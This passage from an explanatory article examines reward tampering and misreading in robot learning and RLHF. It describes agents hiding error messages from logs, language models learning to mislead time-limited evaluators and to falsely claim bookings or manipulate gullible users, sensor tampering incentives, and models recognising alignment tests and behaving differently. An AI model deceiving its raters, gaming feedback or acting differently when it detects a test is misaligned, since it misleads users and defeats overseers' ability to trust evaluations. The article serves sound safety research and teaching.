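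Another of the team's experiments shows that a judge can tell the drawers apart from camera images if it learns from correct labels for that task. The team trained a small classifier on 384 attempts at this one task, labeled from simulator state. Singh and colleagues had obtained such labels by asking a person. The classifier's only inputs were features from the policy's two cameras, yet it gave wrong-drawer failures low scores. Starting from a different initial policy, training with this classifier raised success by 15.8 points and added no wrong-drawer failures, while training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points.

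### Did any policy interfere with the camera?

The wrong-drawer failures are misreadings, because no policy altered the camera or Robometer. The experiment also included a version of the earlier restore-and-reread test for tampering. As a control for the repair, Luo and colleagues rendered the finished attempts again without moving any objects back, and the new images led to the same problem. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512, and in the stacking task all three runs stacked the decoy more often than before. The false successes in generated video were harder to classify.

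Luo and colleagues report no case of an arm moving or covering the reward camera, but their experiments left little opportunity for this. A simulated camera is normally a viewpoint with no body, so an arm can block its view but can't knock it over. The policies had already finished training when they ran on the physical arm, so interfering with a camera there could not have brought them any reward.

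Another reason misreadings might appear before tampering is that the formula multiplies existing frequencies, and the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven. Suppose it also blocked the camera in 1 attempt in 10,000, and that blocking scored a perfect 1.0. With the earlier invented scores and $\beta = 0.5$, blocking would rise to only about 4 attempts in 10,000, but with much stronger optimisation, at $\beta = 0.05$, it would rise to about 49 percent of attempts.

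A real learning algorithm has to produce the behaviour by chance before it can learn it. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 attempts, a training run of 5,040 attempts has about a 40 percent chance of including it at least once. The chance would be higher with a longer run or a policy that already moves the arm near the camera.

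## What happens when the reward is a person's report?

A person who rewards an agent can judge only what they see, so the agent can raise its reward by changing how things look. This can happen even in a simulator that stores the fact the person is trying to judge.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents on tasks that people recognise easily but struggle to write as a formula, such as a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them access to the reward function. Their method runs in a loop:

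1. The agent acts, at first randomly.
2. A person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal.
3. Software fits a reward model to the person's choices so far.
4. The agent learns from the reward model's scores, and the software asks the person about new pairs of clips, chosen where it is least certain which is better.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. A reward formula that the team had spent two hours writing produced a less elegant flip. Researchers now call learning from human choices *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) and use it widely to train language models.

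In another task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object. Dharna and colleagues point out that the people judging it saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were holding the object. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

The false grasp is a misreading, like the gripper hovering in front of a lens. The simulator had the positions of the hand and the object throughout, so with the same hand and physics, a contact check like the one in ManiSkill would have given no reward for hovering. Whether an agent can earn reward by only appearing to succeed therefore depends on the source of the reward, and running the task in a simulator does not prevent this by itself.

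### What a person infers from part of the state

Someone who sees only a video or a log has to guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model that guess. Let $\tau$ be everything that happens in an attempt, $G(\tau)$ its true return, and $O(\tau)$ the part that the person observes. The person's belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$ is the probability they assign to each attempt $\tau'$ that might explain what they saw. To them, the attempt appears to be worth

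$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

In the model, a person comparing attempts $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ prefers $\tau_1$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2)))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person chooses. Even unlimited comparisons reveal only differences in *apparent* return. Standard RLHF therefore searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, which may not be the policy with the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$.

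The *overestimation error* of an attempt is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau))$. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than the reference's. The reference is normally the truly best policy. The definition doesn't require intent.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has installed some graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a program that needs them. It can also add a command that keeps any error message out of the log, which is all the person sees. Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the person thinks the agent is as likely to have stopped there as to have hidden a failure.

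| Outcome | True return | What the log contains | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Success | 11 |
| Installation fails, error logged | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −5 | Drivers only | −2 |
| Agent stops after the drivers | 1 | Drivers only | −2 |

The last two outcomes look identical, so both appear to be worth $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 1 = -2$. An agent that logs errors has a true and apparent average return of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3.5$. An agent that hides them has a true average of 3 but an apparent average of 4.5, so training selects it. This is deceptive inflation, because its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the agent that logs errors.

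A more suspicious person would be harder to fool. If they believe with probability $q$ that a silent log hides a failure, that log appears to them to be worth $1 - 6q$. The honest agent gets the higher reward only when this value falls below −4, which happens when $q$ exceeds 5/6, or about 83 percent.

A person's suspicion can also lead training to select a worse policy. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten and $q$ is 0.9. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1, but this person estimates its return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged has an average return of −2.5, which the person estimates correctly because failures are visible, so training selects that policy instead. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: compared with the best policy, the selected one has a lower true return, but the person underestimates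 it by less. They prove that if the observation is a deterministic function of the state, any policy RLHF selects that is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

They also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what the person believes on seeing each log. In three of four test cases, this led to the policy that was actually best, where the standard method had failed. The exception was the example in the table. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the algorithm can't learn from the person's choices how much each kind of success is worth. It could still learn a reward that favoured hiding errors.

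### Evaluators with ten minutes to check a program

Lang and colleagues model evaluators with equations, whereas *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people, who judged the work of two small language models before and after RLHF. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For both tasks, the team had correct answers to compare with the evaluators' verdicts.

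For the passages, the training reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and a more general one trained on the preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For programming, the team had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

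The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, on 250 questions per task. The evaluators had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They could read the passage when judging an answer, and write tests and run the code when judging a program.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
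|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the team trained models on correctness itself, the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

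Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward model received none of the passage, and the answering model received only its beginning. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound correct. When Chandna's team repeated the training with the general reward model, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

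They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original pattern.

A second account of this work, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents, and that RLHF software commonly shortens inputs. The first point is reasonable, since real evaluators often can't check everything. But it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the answering model too, and an experiment in which neither model can find the truth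 is a poor guide to ordinary training.

The criticism is weaker for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna's team would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the original study, people did accept more of the models' wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them, whatever made the models misleading. It is still uncertain how often normal training produces such a model.

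### Ratings from the people being served

Chandna's team accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that production systems have already misled people, and attribute those cases to feedback from users. Users rate their own conversations, in which they have told the model about themselves, while a paid evaluator judges a stranger's conversation, which gives the model no information about the evaluator.

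Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and produced a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the team repeatedly retrained the model on these ratings. The conversations fell into four groups:

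- In booking conversations, the user wanted a ticket but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
- In advice conversations, the user was unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The simulation gave those users a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
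- In therapy conversations, the user already wanted to do something harmful and rewarded encouragement, which the model learned to give.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The team had designed users who would reward it, so this result alone doesn't show how common the behaviour would be with real people. In a more demanding test, only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

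Similar behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These are still small models from 2024, and training over conversations of up to 10 steps was too unstable to show whether longer interactions make manipulation worse.

### Changing what people believe and changing what they want

A person's rating depends on what they think happened and on what they want. An agent can raise the rating by misleading them about the facts or by changing what they want. Lang and colleagues' model covers only the first method, because it gives the person a fixed reward function. Wen and colleagues' experiment is also about facts, since each answer or program was either right or wrong.

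Williams and colleagues' study includes examples of both misleading the user and changing what the user wants. The false claim about a booking leaves the user wrongly thinking they have the ticket they still want. Asking whether they really want to visit New York in this weather is an attempt to change the wish itself. If it succeeds, the user no longer minds having no ticket, and telling them the truth about the error might not lower the rating at all.

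We can extend the earlier test to people by imagining that we restore the person and any records to their condition before the agent acted on them, then ask the person to rate the same outcome again.

| Case | What the agent affects | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the object | Belief about the facts | Same wrong rating, so misreading |
| Persuasive wrong answer, false claim of a booking | Belief about the facts | A fresh reader is fooled too, so misreading |
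| Error kept out of the log | Belief, through an altered record | The error reappears, so tampering |
| Discouraging the trip | What the user wants | The user wants the ticket again, so tampering |
| Encouraging a first cigarette | The user's choice and later mood | The good mood disappears, so tampering |
| Agreeing with a user's politics | Neither | The user approves as before, so gaming |

The advice case is mixed, because the model changed the user's choice partly by omitting facts. In the political case, the rating correctly measures the user's approval, and the mistake was treating approval as the goal. The same is true for therapy users who already wanted encouragement. All the evidence of changed wishes here comes from simulated users, so it shows what training rewards but not how easily a chatbot could change a real person's mind.

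### Can people investigate in ways a sensor can't?

Unlike a fixed camera, a person judging whether the hand is really holding the object can ask for another view, compare cases, and change their mind when they discover a trick. In the grasping task, for example, people noticed the problem and added white lines to the picture, which a fixed sensor would not have done. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' study also came from people, who worked without a time limit. Groups of three to five readers settled the passage questions, and people wrote the full sets of program tests.

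People can often find the truth if they have enough time. The evaluators had 3 minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which would probably take 15 minutes to read. Judgments without a time limit cost too much to collect for every training example. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgments, based on full information, with many cheap ones.

Within those limits, evaluators accepted 47.9 percent of the trained model's wrong programs, compared with 29.6 percent of the original model's, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but usually failed the evaluators'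 first test.

Comparing more examples doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. If two clips come from the same camera, neither shows the far side of the hand. In Lang and colleagues' model, even infinitely many comparisons recover only apparent returns. Decoupled approval doesn't help either, because it prevents a sound judgment from being corrupted before it reaches the learning algorithm, and here the judgment itself is wrong.

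Revising one's beliefs is more promising. In the CUDA example, honest logging would become the agent's better strategy if the person grew suspicious enough. Lang and colleagues also show that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy, and how the world responds to it, would on average value the policy correctly. In practice, the policy keeps changing during training, so people have to keep relearning how the agent behaves.

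Williams and colleagues tested an automated version of this scrutiny, in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini often missed. Even when ordinary safety examples made up 75 percent of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little.

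A model that misbehaves only with certain users is harder for a reviewer to catch. If it misbehaves with 2 percent of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13 percent chance of seeing no bad ones. Asking the model for its reasoning may not help much. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private space to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

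Users discover some tricks without investigating, as when a traveller arrives at the airport and finds that no ticket was booked. By then, the traveller's thumbs up may already have been used for training. A designer could ask for the rating after the trip instead. This would catch the false booking, but it would miss cases where the user was talked out of going.

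## Does training in simulation keep tampering out of the real world?

If an engineer trains a robot entirely in simulation, with rewards read from simulator state, and then stops its learning, training has given the robot no incentive to tamper with real sensors, because no real measurement has affected its policy. This protection ends once the engineer uses real measurements to change the policy or to choose between policies, and engineers have good reasons to do both.

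### Training on the full state, acting on images

A policy on a real robot can use only what the robot senses, but its training can use everything the simulator stores. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, combined the two in an *actor-critic* algorithm, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor. Pinto's team gave the critic the simulator state $s$ and the actor only a camera image $o$. The process runs as follows:

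1. The software sets up a simulated scene with random textures, lighting and camera position. Later projects also vary physical properties such as friction and mass.
2. The actor receives an image and picks an action, $a = \pi(o)$.
3. The reward code reads the state and returns 1 if the block is within a set distance of its goal, and 0 otherwise.
4. The algorithm trains the critic $Q$ so that $Q(s, a)$ moves towards $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(o'))$, where $s'$ and $o'$ are the next state and image. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a step that earns nothing but leads to a position valued at 0.9 has a target of about 0.88.
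5. The algorithm adjusts the actor to increase $Q(s, \pi(o))$.
6. After training, the engineer discards the critic and the reward code and runs the actor on the robot.

The privileged state affects the actor only through the adjustments in step 5, so the finished actor can work without it. The randomisation in step 1 keeps the actor from relying on details that exist only in the simulator's pictures. Pinto's robot picked up, pushed and moved a block without any training on real data. The team still had to fill gaps in the real camera's depth readings and cover or recolour black parts of the robot.

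### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used the same division on a much larger scale. Existing software computed the solution, so the policy only had to turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the cube to bring another face to the top. The simulated reward was the reduction in distance to the current goal, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the cube. The critic received exact positions and velocities, while the policy received noisy versions of the measurements it would have on the robot.

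The team couldn't model a real cube accurately, so they trained the policy on many different simulated ones. Training began with a single set of physical properties. Whenever the policy did well at the edge of a property's range, the software widened that range. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

On the real hand, a network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. The team measured the angles of the six faces with either the cameras or sensors inside the cube. The sensors had an average error of about 6 degrees. In each of 10 trials, the hand had to apply a fixed 43-move scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving it. With the sensors inside the cube, the best policy completed at least half of the scramble in 60 percent of trials and all of it in 20 percent. With cameras alone, the figures were 20 percent and 0 percent.

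The paper reports how many goals the hand achieved, but not which instrument was used to detect them. The system probably used the same estimates that guided the policy, since it had to register one goal before setting the next. If so, a wrong reading could have inflated the count, but it couldn't have changed the policy, which was no longer training.

### Improving a real policy in simulation

SCORE, the method in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, is a recent example of this pipeline. It starts with a policy that already works to some extent on the real robot. People remotely controlled a robot hand to record 890 demonstrations of eight tasks. For each task, a network learned to turn the robot's observations and random noise into an action like those in the demonstrations.

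The team froze this base policy and trained a second, smaller network in simulation to choose the noise. Changing the noise changes the action, but only to one the base policy could already produce. The second network can also add a small correction. Its critic receives privileged state, and the reward is the task's success condition, with small penalties for fast or abrupt movements.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
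|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO, with no limit on new behaviour | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo, with a penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy only | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

These are averages over the eight tasks, with 8 to 24 real trials for each. Some policies did better on the real robot because the simulated conditions varied more widely. FPO, by contrast, did well in simulation partly by exploiting unrealistic physics. For example, it struck the table and trapped a ball in a way that failed on the real robot. This shows that the behavior transferred poorly, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

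SCORE's limit on new actions could also make tampering less likely. If no demonstrator reached for the camera, both the base policy and the improved policy will rarely move towards it. But the limit applies to each action separately, so a series of ordinary movements could still end at the camera.

### Why a frozen policy has no incentive to tamper

Suppose two laboratories train a policy with the same simulator and the same random numbers. One has its camera bolted to the wall, and the other has its camera on a wobbly tripod. Both get the same policy, because the training did not depend on either camera.

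We can write this as $\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta J_{\text{sim}}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of the policy's weights and $J_{\text{sim}}$ is the expected total reward in simulation. The corruption function $C$, which describes how a laboratory's reward channel distorts the true reward, does not appear in $J_{\text{sim}}$. Changing $C$ therefore can't change $\theta^*$, however easy the camera is to knock over and however large the false reward would be.

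After deployment, the weights stay at $\theta^*$. If the arm bumps the tripod and a screen in the laboratory shows a success, the arm is no more likely to bump it next time, because no reward reaches the policy and no algorithm updates it. Bolting down the tripod and improving the classifier make tampering harder or less rewarding, but a frozen policy trained on simulator state doesn't need either to keep it from learning to tamper.

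This argument holds only if the simulated reward comes from the state. When it came from simulated camera images in the drawer experiment, the real arm repeated the mistakes that had earned reward in simulation. The argument also covers only the sensors that produce reward, because training can reward a policy for controlling the sensors it *sees* with. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) kept even the final fine-tuning in simulation, and the resulting humanoid policy learned to keep the door handle in view, which helps the robot open the door.

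A policy with frozen weights can also adapt while it runs, if it has a memory. In simulated tests of the cube policy, flips took about 1.6 seconds less as a trial went on. When the researchers disabled a joint partway through, failures jumped and then declined. The policy's memory stored information about the hand and the cube, but its inputs didn't include a reward. If an engineer gave such a policy a camera-based score as an input, it might learn during a trial which movements increased the score.

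A policy trained only in simulation has had no reason to tamper with the camera, but it has also had no reason to avoid it. If the simulated scene omits the camera's mount, the arm may learn a route that passes through the mount's position and then hit the real mount by accident. The engineer also can't learn from training how the policy would respond to a chance to increase its reward by tampering, because training never provided one. Even if the engineer knows what training rewarded, the policy may have learned to pursue something else.

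### Fine-tuning on the real robot

Policies trained in simulation often still need improvement on real robots. SCORE pushed a ball into a goal in only 60 percent of real trials. When the team added unfamiliar cubes to the bottle-grasping task and trained with them in simulation, success reached 56 percent, and only on one side of the workspace. An obvious next step is to continue training on the robot itself.

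*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) took policies trained in simulation and continued training them on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car, in more than 100 training runs. A critic trained in simulation can misjudge real experience and damage a good policy before the critic adapts. The recipe therefore keeps earlier data and delays updates to the actor. This makes training more stable, but it doesn't make the reward harder to tamper with.

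*TwinBridge* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, first trains the policy in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the real workspace. The policy then continues to learn on the real robot, where a frozen visual reward model computes the reward and provides feedback on events and progress. A human operator can replace the policy's actions at any time. In this second stage, what the policy and critics learn depends on camera images of a space where the robot is moving.

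Even if the reward model is frozen, the arm can still change what the camera records. Freezing also leaves the model's mistakes in place, whereas Singh and colleagues used human answers to correct their classifier during training. The operator may offer better protection by taking over whenever the arm heads for the camera, which gives the policy fewer chances to learn that covering it raises the reward.

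Training in simulation first still helps, because a robot that is already good at its task has less to gain from tampering. In the earlier example of a sensor that counts blocks, tampering paid in any task longer than 3.3 steps. If training in simulation doubles honest earnings $h$ from 0.4 to 0.8 per step, while the false reading $g$ stays at 1 and turning the sensor still takes $k = 2$ steps, the threshold becomes

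$$\frac{gk}{g-h} = \frac{1 \times 2}{1 - 0.8} = 10 \text{ steps}.$$

### Learning from deployed robots

A company can also collect recordings from its robots, train a new version on them and send it out to replace the old one. Learning then continues from version to version, even though each one is frozen while it works. The Physical Intelligence robot that folds laundry learned from attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures. If a sensor supplies these labels instead, any behaviour that fools it can be labelled a success and learned by the next version.

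This can happen even if the company only copies successful attempts and never computes a reward. Suppose 0.5 percent of attempts end with the camera covered, and the software always counts these as successes. Honest attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, with failures due to bad luck. The company keeps the apparent successes and trains the next version to imitate them. The share of attempts that cover the camera becomes

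$$\frac{0.005}{0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.6} \approx 0.8\%.$$

Each round multiplies the ratio of camera-covering attempts to honest attempts by $1/0.6$. After five rounds, about 6 percent of attempts cover the camera, and after ten rounds about 45 percent do. This share would grow more slowly if honest attempts became more reliable.

Data from real robots does not have to create this incentive. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, trained a robot hand to manipulate objects by touch, which is difficult to simulate. They are a different group from the one behind *HaWMPO*. Their method has four steps:

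1. A policy learns in simulation to use the object's position and orientation.
2. It runs on a real hand in a workspace with several cameras and markers on the object, which supply those measurements.
3. The team records the hand's touch readings together with the internal summary that the policy computes from its inputs.
4. A second network learns to produce the same summary from touch and joint readings, so the finished robot needs no cameras. The team repeats the process with data from partly trained versions.

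On a benchmark for rotating objects in the hand, this improved performance by 182 percent. A faulty camera could cause the second network to learn a wrong summary, but the training doesn't score attempts or favour those with good readings. If the hand knocked a camera, the error would enter the data without making the hand more likely to knock the camera again.

### Choosing among frozen policies

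Engineers often train several policies and keep the one that works best on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues compared four policies on the real cube. The SCORE team tested five settings of RialTo in simulation and on hardware and used the best one in their comparison.

Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies to put a block in a bin, all with rewards read from simulator state. Each policy then makes 50 attempts on the real robot, and a classifier uses camera images to label each attempt a success or failure. Nineteen of the policies succeed 60 to 80 percent of the time, and the classifier scores them about right. The twentieth succeeds only 55 percent of the time, but it withdraws the arm in an unusually wide arc. On the real table, this drags a cleaning cloth over the camera. The classifier was never trained on completely dark images and happens to label them successes, so the policy scores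 100 percent and the engineer selects it.

No policy had an incentive to cover the camera. The wide arc was an accident of training, and it was harmless in the simulator, which had no cloth. But choosing the policy with the highest score favours any accident that raises the score. Covering the camera with the cloth counts as tampering under the earlier test, because the false successes would disappear if someone uncovered the camera and took the reading again.

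The risk grows with the number of candidates. If each has a 1 percent chance of a habit like this, the chance that at least one of 20 has it is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 percent, and that candidate would probably win. The SCORE team tried 150 configurations of FPO. In a search of that size with scores based on camera images, the chance would have been about 78 percent. If the scores had been computed from simulator state, the habit would have brought no advantage.

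Kumar and colleagues note that the true reward may be efficiently computable only in simulation, so a laboratory has to evaluate its policies through sensors or people. Once an engineer uses that evaluation to choose which policy to keep, the evaluation becomes feedback too. Selection is easier to check than fine-tuning, because a person can watch the chosen policy make a few attempts before anyone relies on its score.

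### What makes tampering more or less likely

The risk in each of these cases depends partly on how far the sensor is from the robot's workspace. A camera on the far wall is harder to disturb than one on a tripod beside the bin, so tampering with it is worthwhile only in longer tasks. Some designs don't allow any separation. The reward classifiers in *WoVR+* use images from one camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, so two of the three cameras move with the arms. The classifiers also don't use the robot's actions or joint positions, which could show that a view changed because the camera moved. The policy learns from generated images, so it can't disturb the real cameras while it learns, but it could if the same classifiers rewarded training on the robot.

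Accidental tampering is more likely when the task brings the robot close to the sensor. The hand couldn't turn the Rubik's cube without handling the sensors inside it. An arm that must reach past a camera to get to the bin will sometimes bump the camera, and the learning algorithm can then reinforce that behavior. Moving the camera away from the arm's normal route may therefore help more than strengthening its mount.

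Learning from a fixed set of recordings is safer than learning on the robot, because the policy can't try new ways of disturbing the equipment. *DiWA* (2025) fine-tuned policies for three real tasks inside a learned world model, without moving the robot, and used a classifier for the reward. The policy could still exploit errors in the model or the classifier. In simulated tests, more accurate rewards led to larger improvements. The protection from using fixed recordings ends if the engineer records the improved policy and trains on those recordings, because the process then becomes the same loop as learning from deployed robots.

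Kumar and colleagues expect more ways of influencing feedback to become practical as systems get better at understanding and changing their surroundings. For example, a robot arm that can't reach the camera now might later learn to push it with a stick.

The *horizon*, meaning how far ahead the learning algorithm counts rewards, matters more on a real robot because damage can outlast an attempt. The bolted-down version of the block-counting sensor takes 20 steps to turn, and suppose each attempt lasts 30 steps. At the original 0.4 per step, an honest attempt earns 12 and a tampering attempt earns only 10. But the sensor stays turned when the next attempt begins, so over ten attempts, honest work earns 120, while turning the sensor once earns 280.

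An algorithm that counts rewards across attempts has an incentive to turn the sensor to raise rewards in later attempts. One that treats each attempt separately does not, but a single accidental turn would still corrupt all the rewards that follow. A simulator resets everything at the start of each attempt, including any simulated sensors, whereas on a real robot someone has to check the sensor between attempts and put it back.

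## What does good behaviour in simulation show about a disposition to tamper?

An agent has a *disposition to tamper* if it would tamper when tampering was possible, known to it and profitable. A simulator that reads reward from its own state never meets all three conditions at once. Agents with and without the disposition can therefore behave identically in such a simulator over any number of attempts, so we learn almost nothing about the disposition from good behaviour there.

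### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new policy would tamper if it could. The policy then goes through a test without tampering. Let $T$ mean that the policy has the disposition and $C$ that its record is clean. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the engineer should now assign to $T$:

$$P(T \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(C \mid T)\,P(T) + P(C \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}.$$

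If a policy without the disposition to tamper always has a clean record, then $P(C \mid \text{not } T) = 1$, and how much a clean record shows depends on how often a policy with the disposition also has one.

| Test | $P(C \mid T)$ | Probability of the disposition after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering is impossible | 1 | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20% |
| The test catches a would-be tamperer half the time | 0.5 | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11% |
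| The same test, but a would-be tamperer recognises it 80% of the time and then behaves well | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8) ≈ 18% |

When tampering is impossible, the probability that the system is disposed to tamper stays at 20 percent even after a million attempts. Repeating a test helps if the test can catch would-be tamperers. Five independent clean results from the test that catches half of them lower the probability from 20 percent to below 1 percent.

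Repeated tests are much less useful if the system can recognise them. If would-be tamperers have an independent 80 percent chance of recognising each test, the probability that the system is one is still 13 percent after five clean results. If instead 80 percent of would-be tamperers recognise every test and the rest recognise none, that probability never falls below about 17 percent, however many tests the engineer runs.

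These figures assume that honest policies never disturb the equipment. In REALab, the agent rewarded from simulator state moved the register blocks in 6 percent of episodes, although it had nothing to gain by doing so. Allowing for such accidents raises the 11 percent figure to only about 12 percent.

A stronger assumption is that would-be tamperers otherwise behave like other agents. If agents that exploit faulty physics or badly written reward formulas are also more likely to tamper, such exploits in a simulator are some evidence of a disposition to tamper, and their absence is weak evidence against it. There may be such a link in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to cheat on coding tests was more than twice as sensitive as the original model to its beliefs about its grader's preferences.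 Nobody seems to have measured a similar link in robots.

### Models that recognise tests

The 80 percent in the table is invented, but researchers have measured *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They gave it alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has a reason to. The model's written reasoning mentioned being in such a test in 2 percent of samples early on and 20.6 percent later.

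The training had included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the model's mentions of alignment tests stayed at zero, so it had not simply started mentioning them everywhere.

If a would-be tamperer recognised 20.6 percent of tests and behaved well in all of them, a clean result from the half-effective test would leave the engineer with a 13 percent probability that the model would tamper, instead of 11 percent. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, therefore showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked them short questions about which was which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors.

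Other figures measure only what models write. Li's team cites Anthropic's report that remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports about 9 percent for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. The tests differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that awareness of being tested has fallen.

Recognising a test matters here only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, o3's remarks about being tested influenced how often it misbehaved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary finding by Knecht and colleagues that such remarks have little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment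 because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

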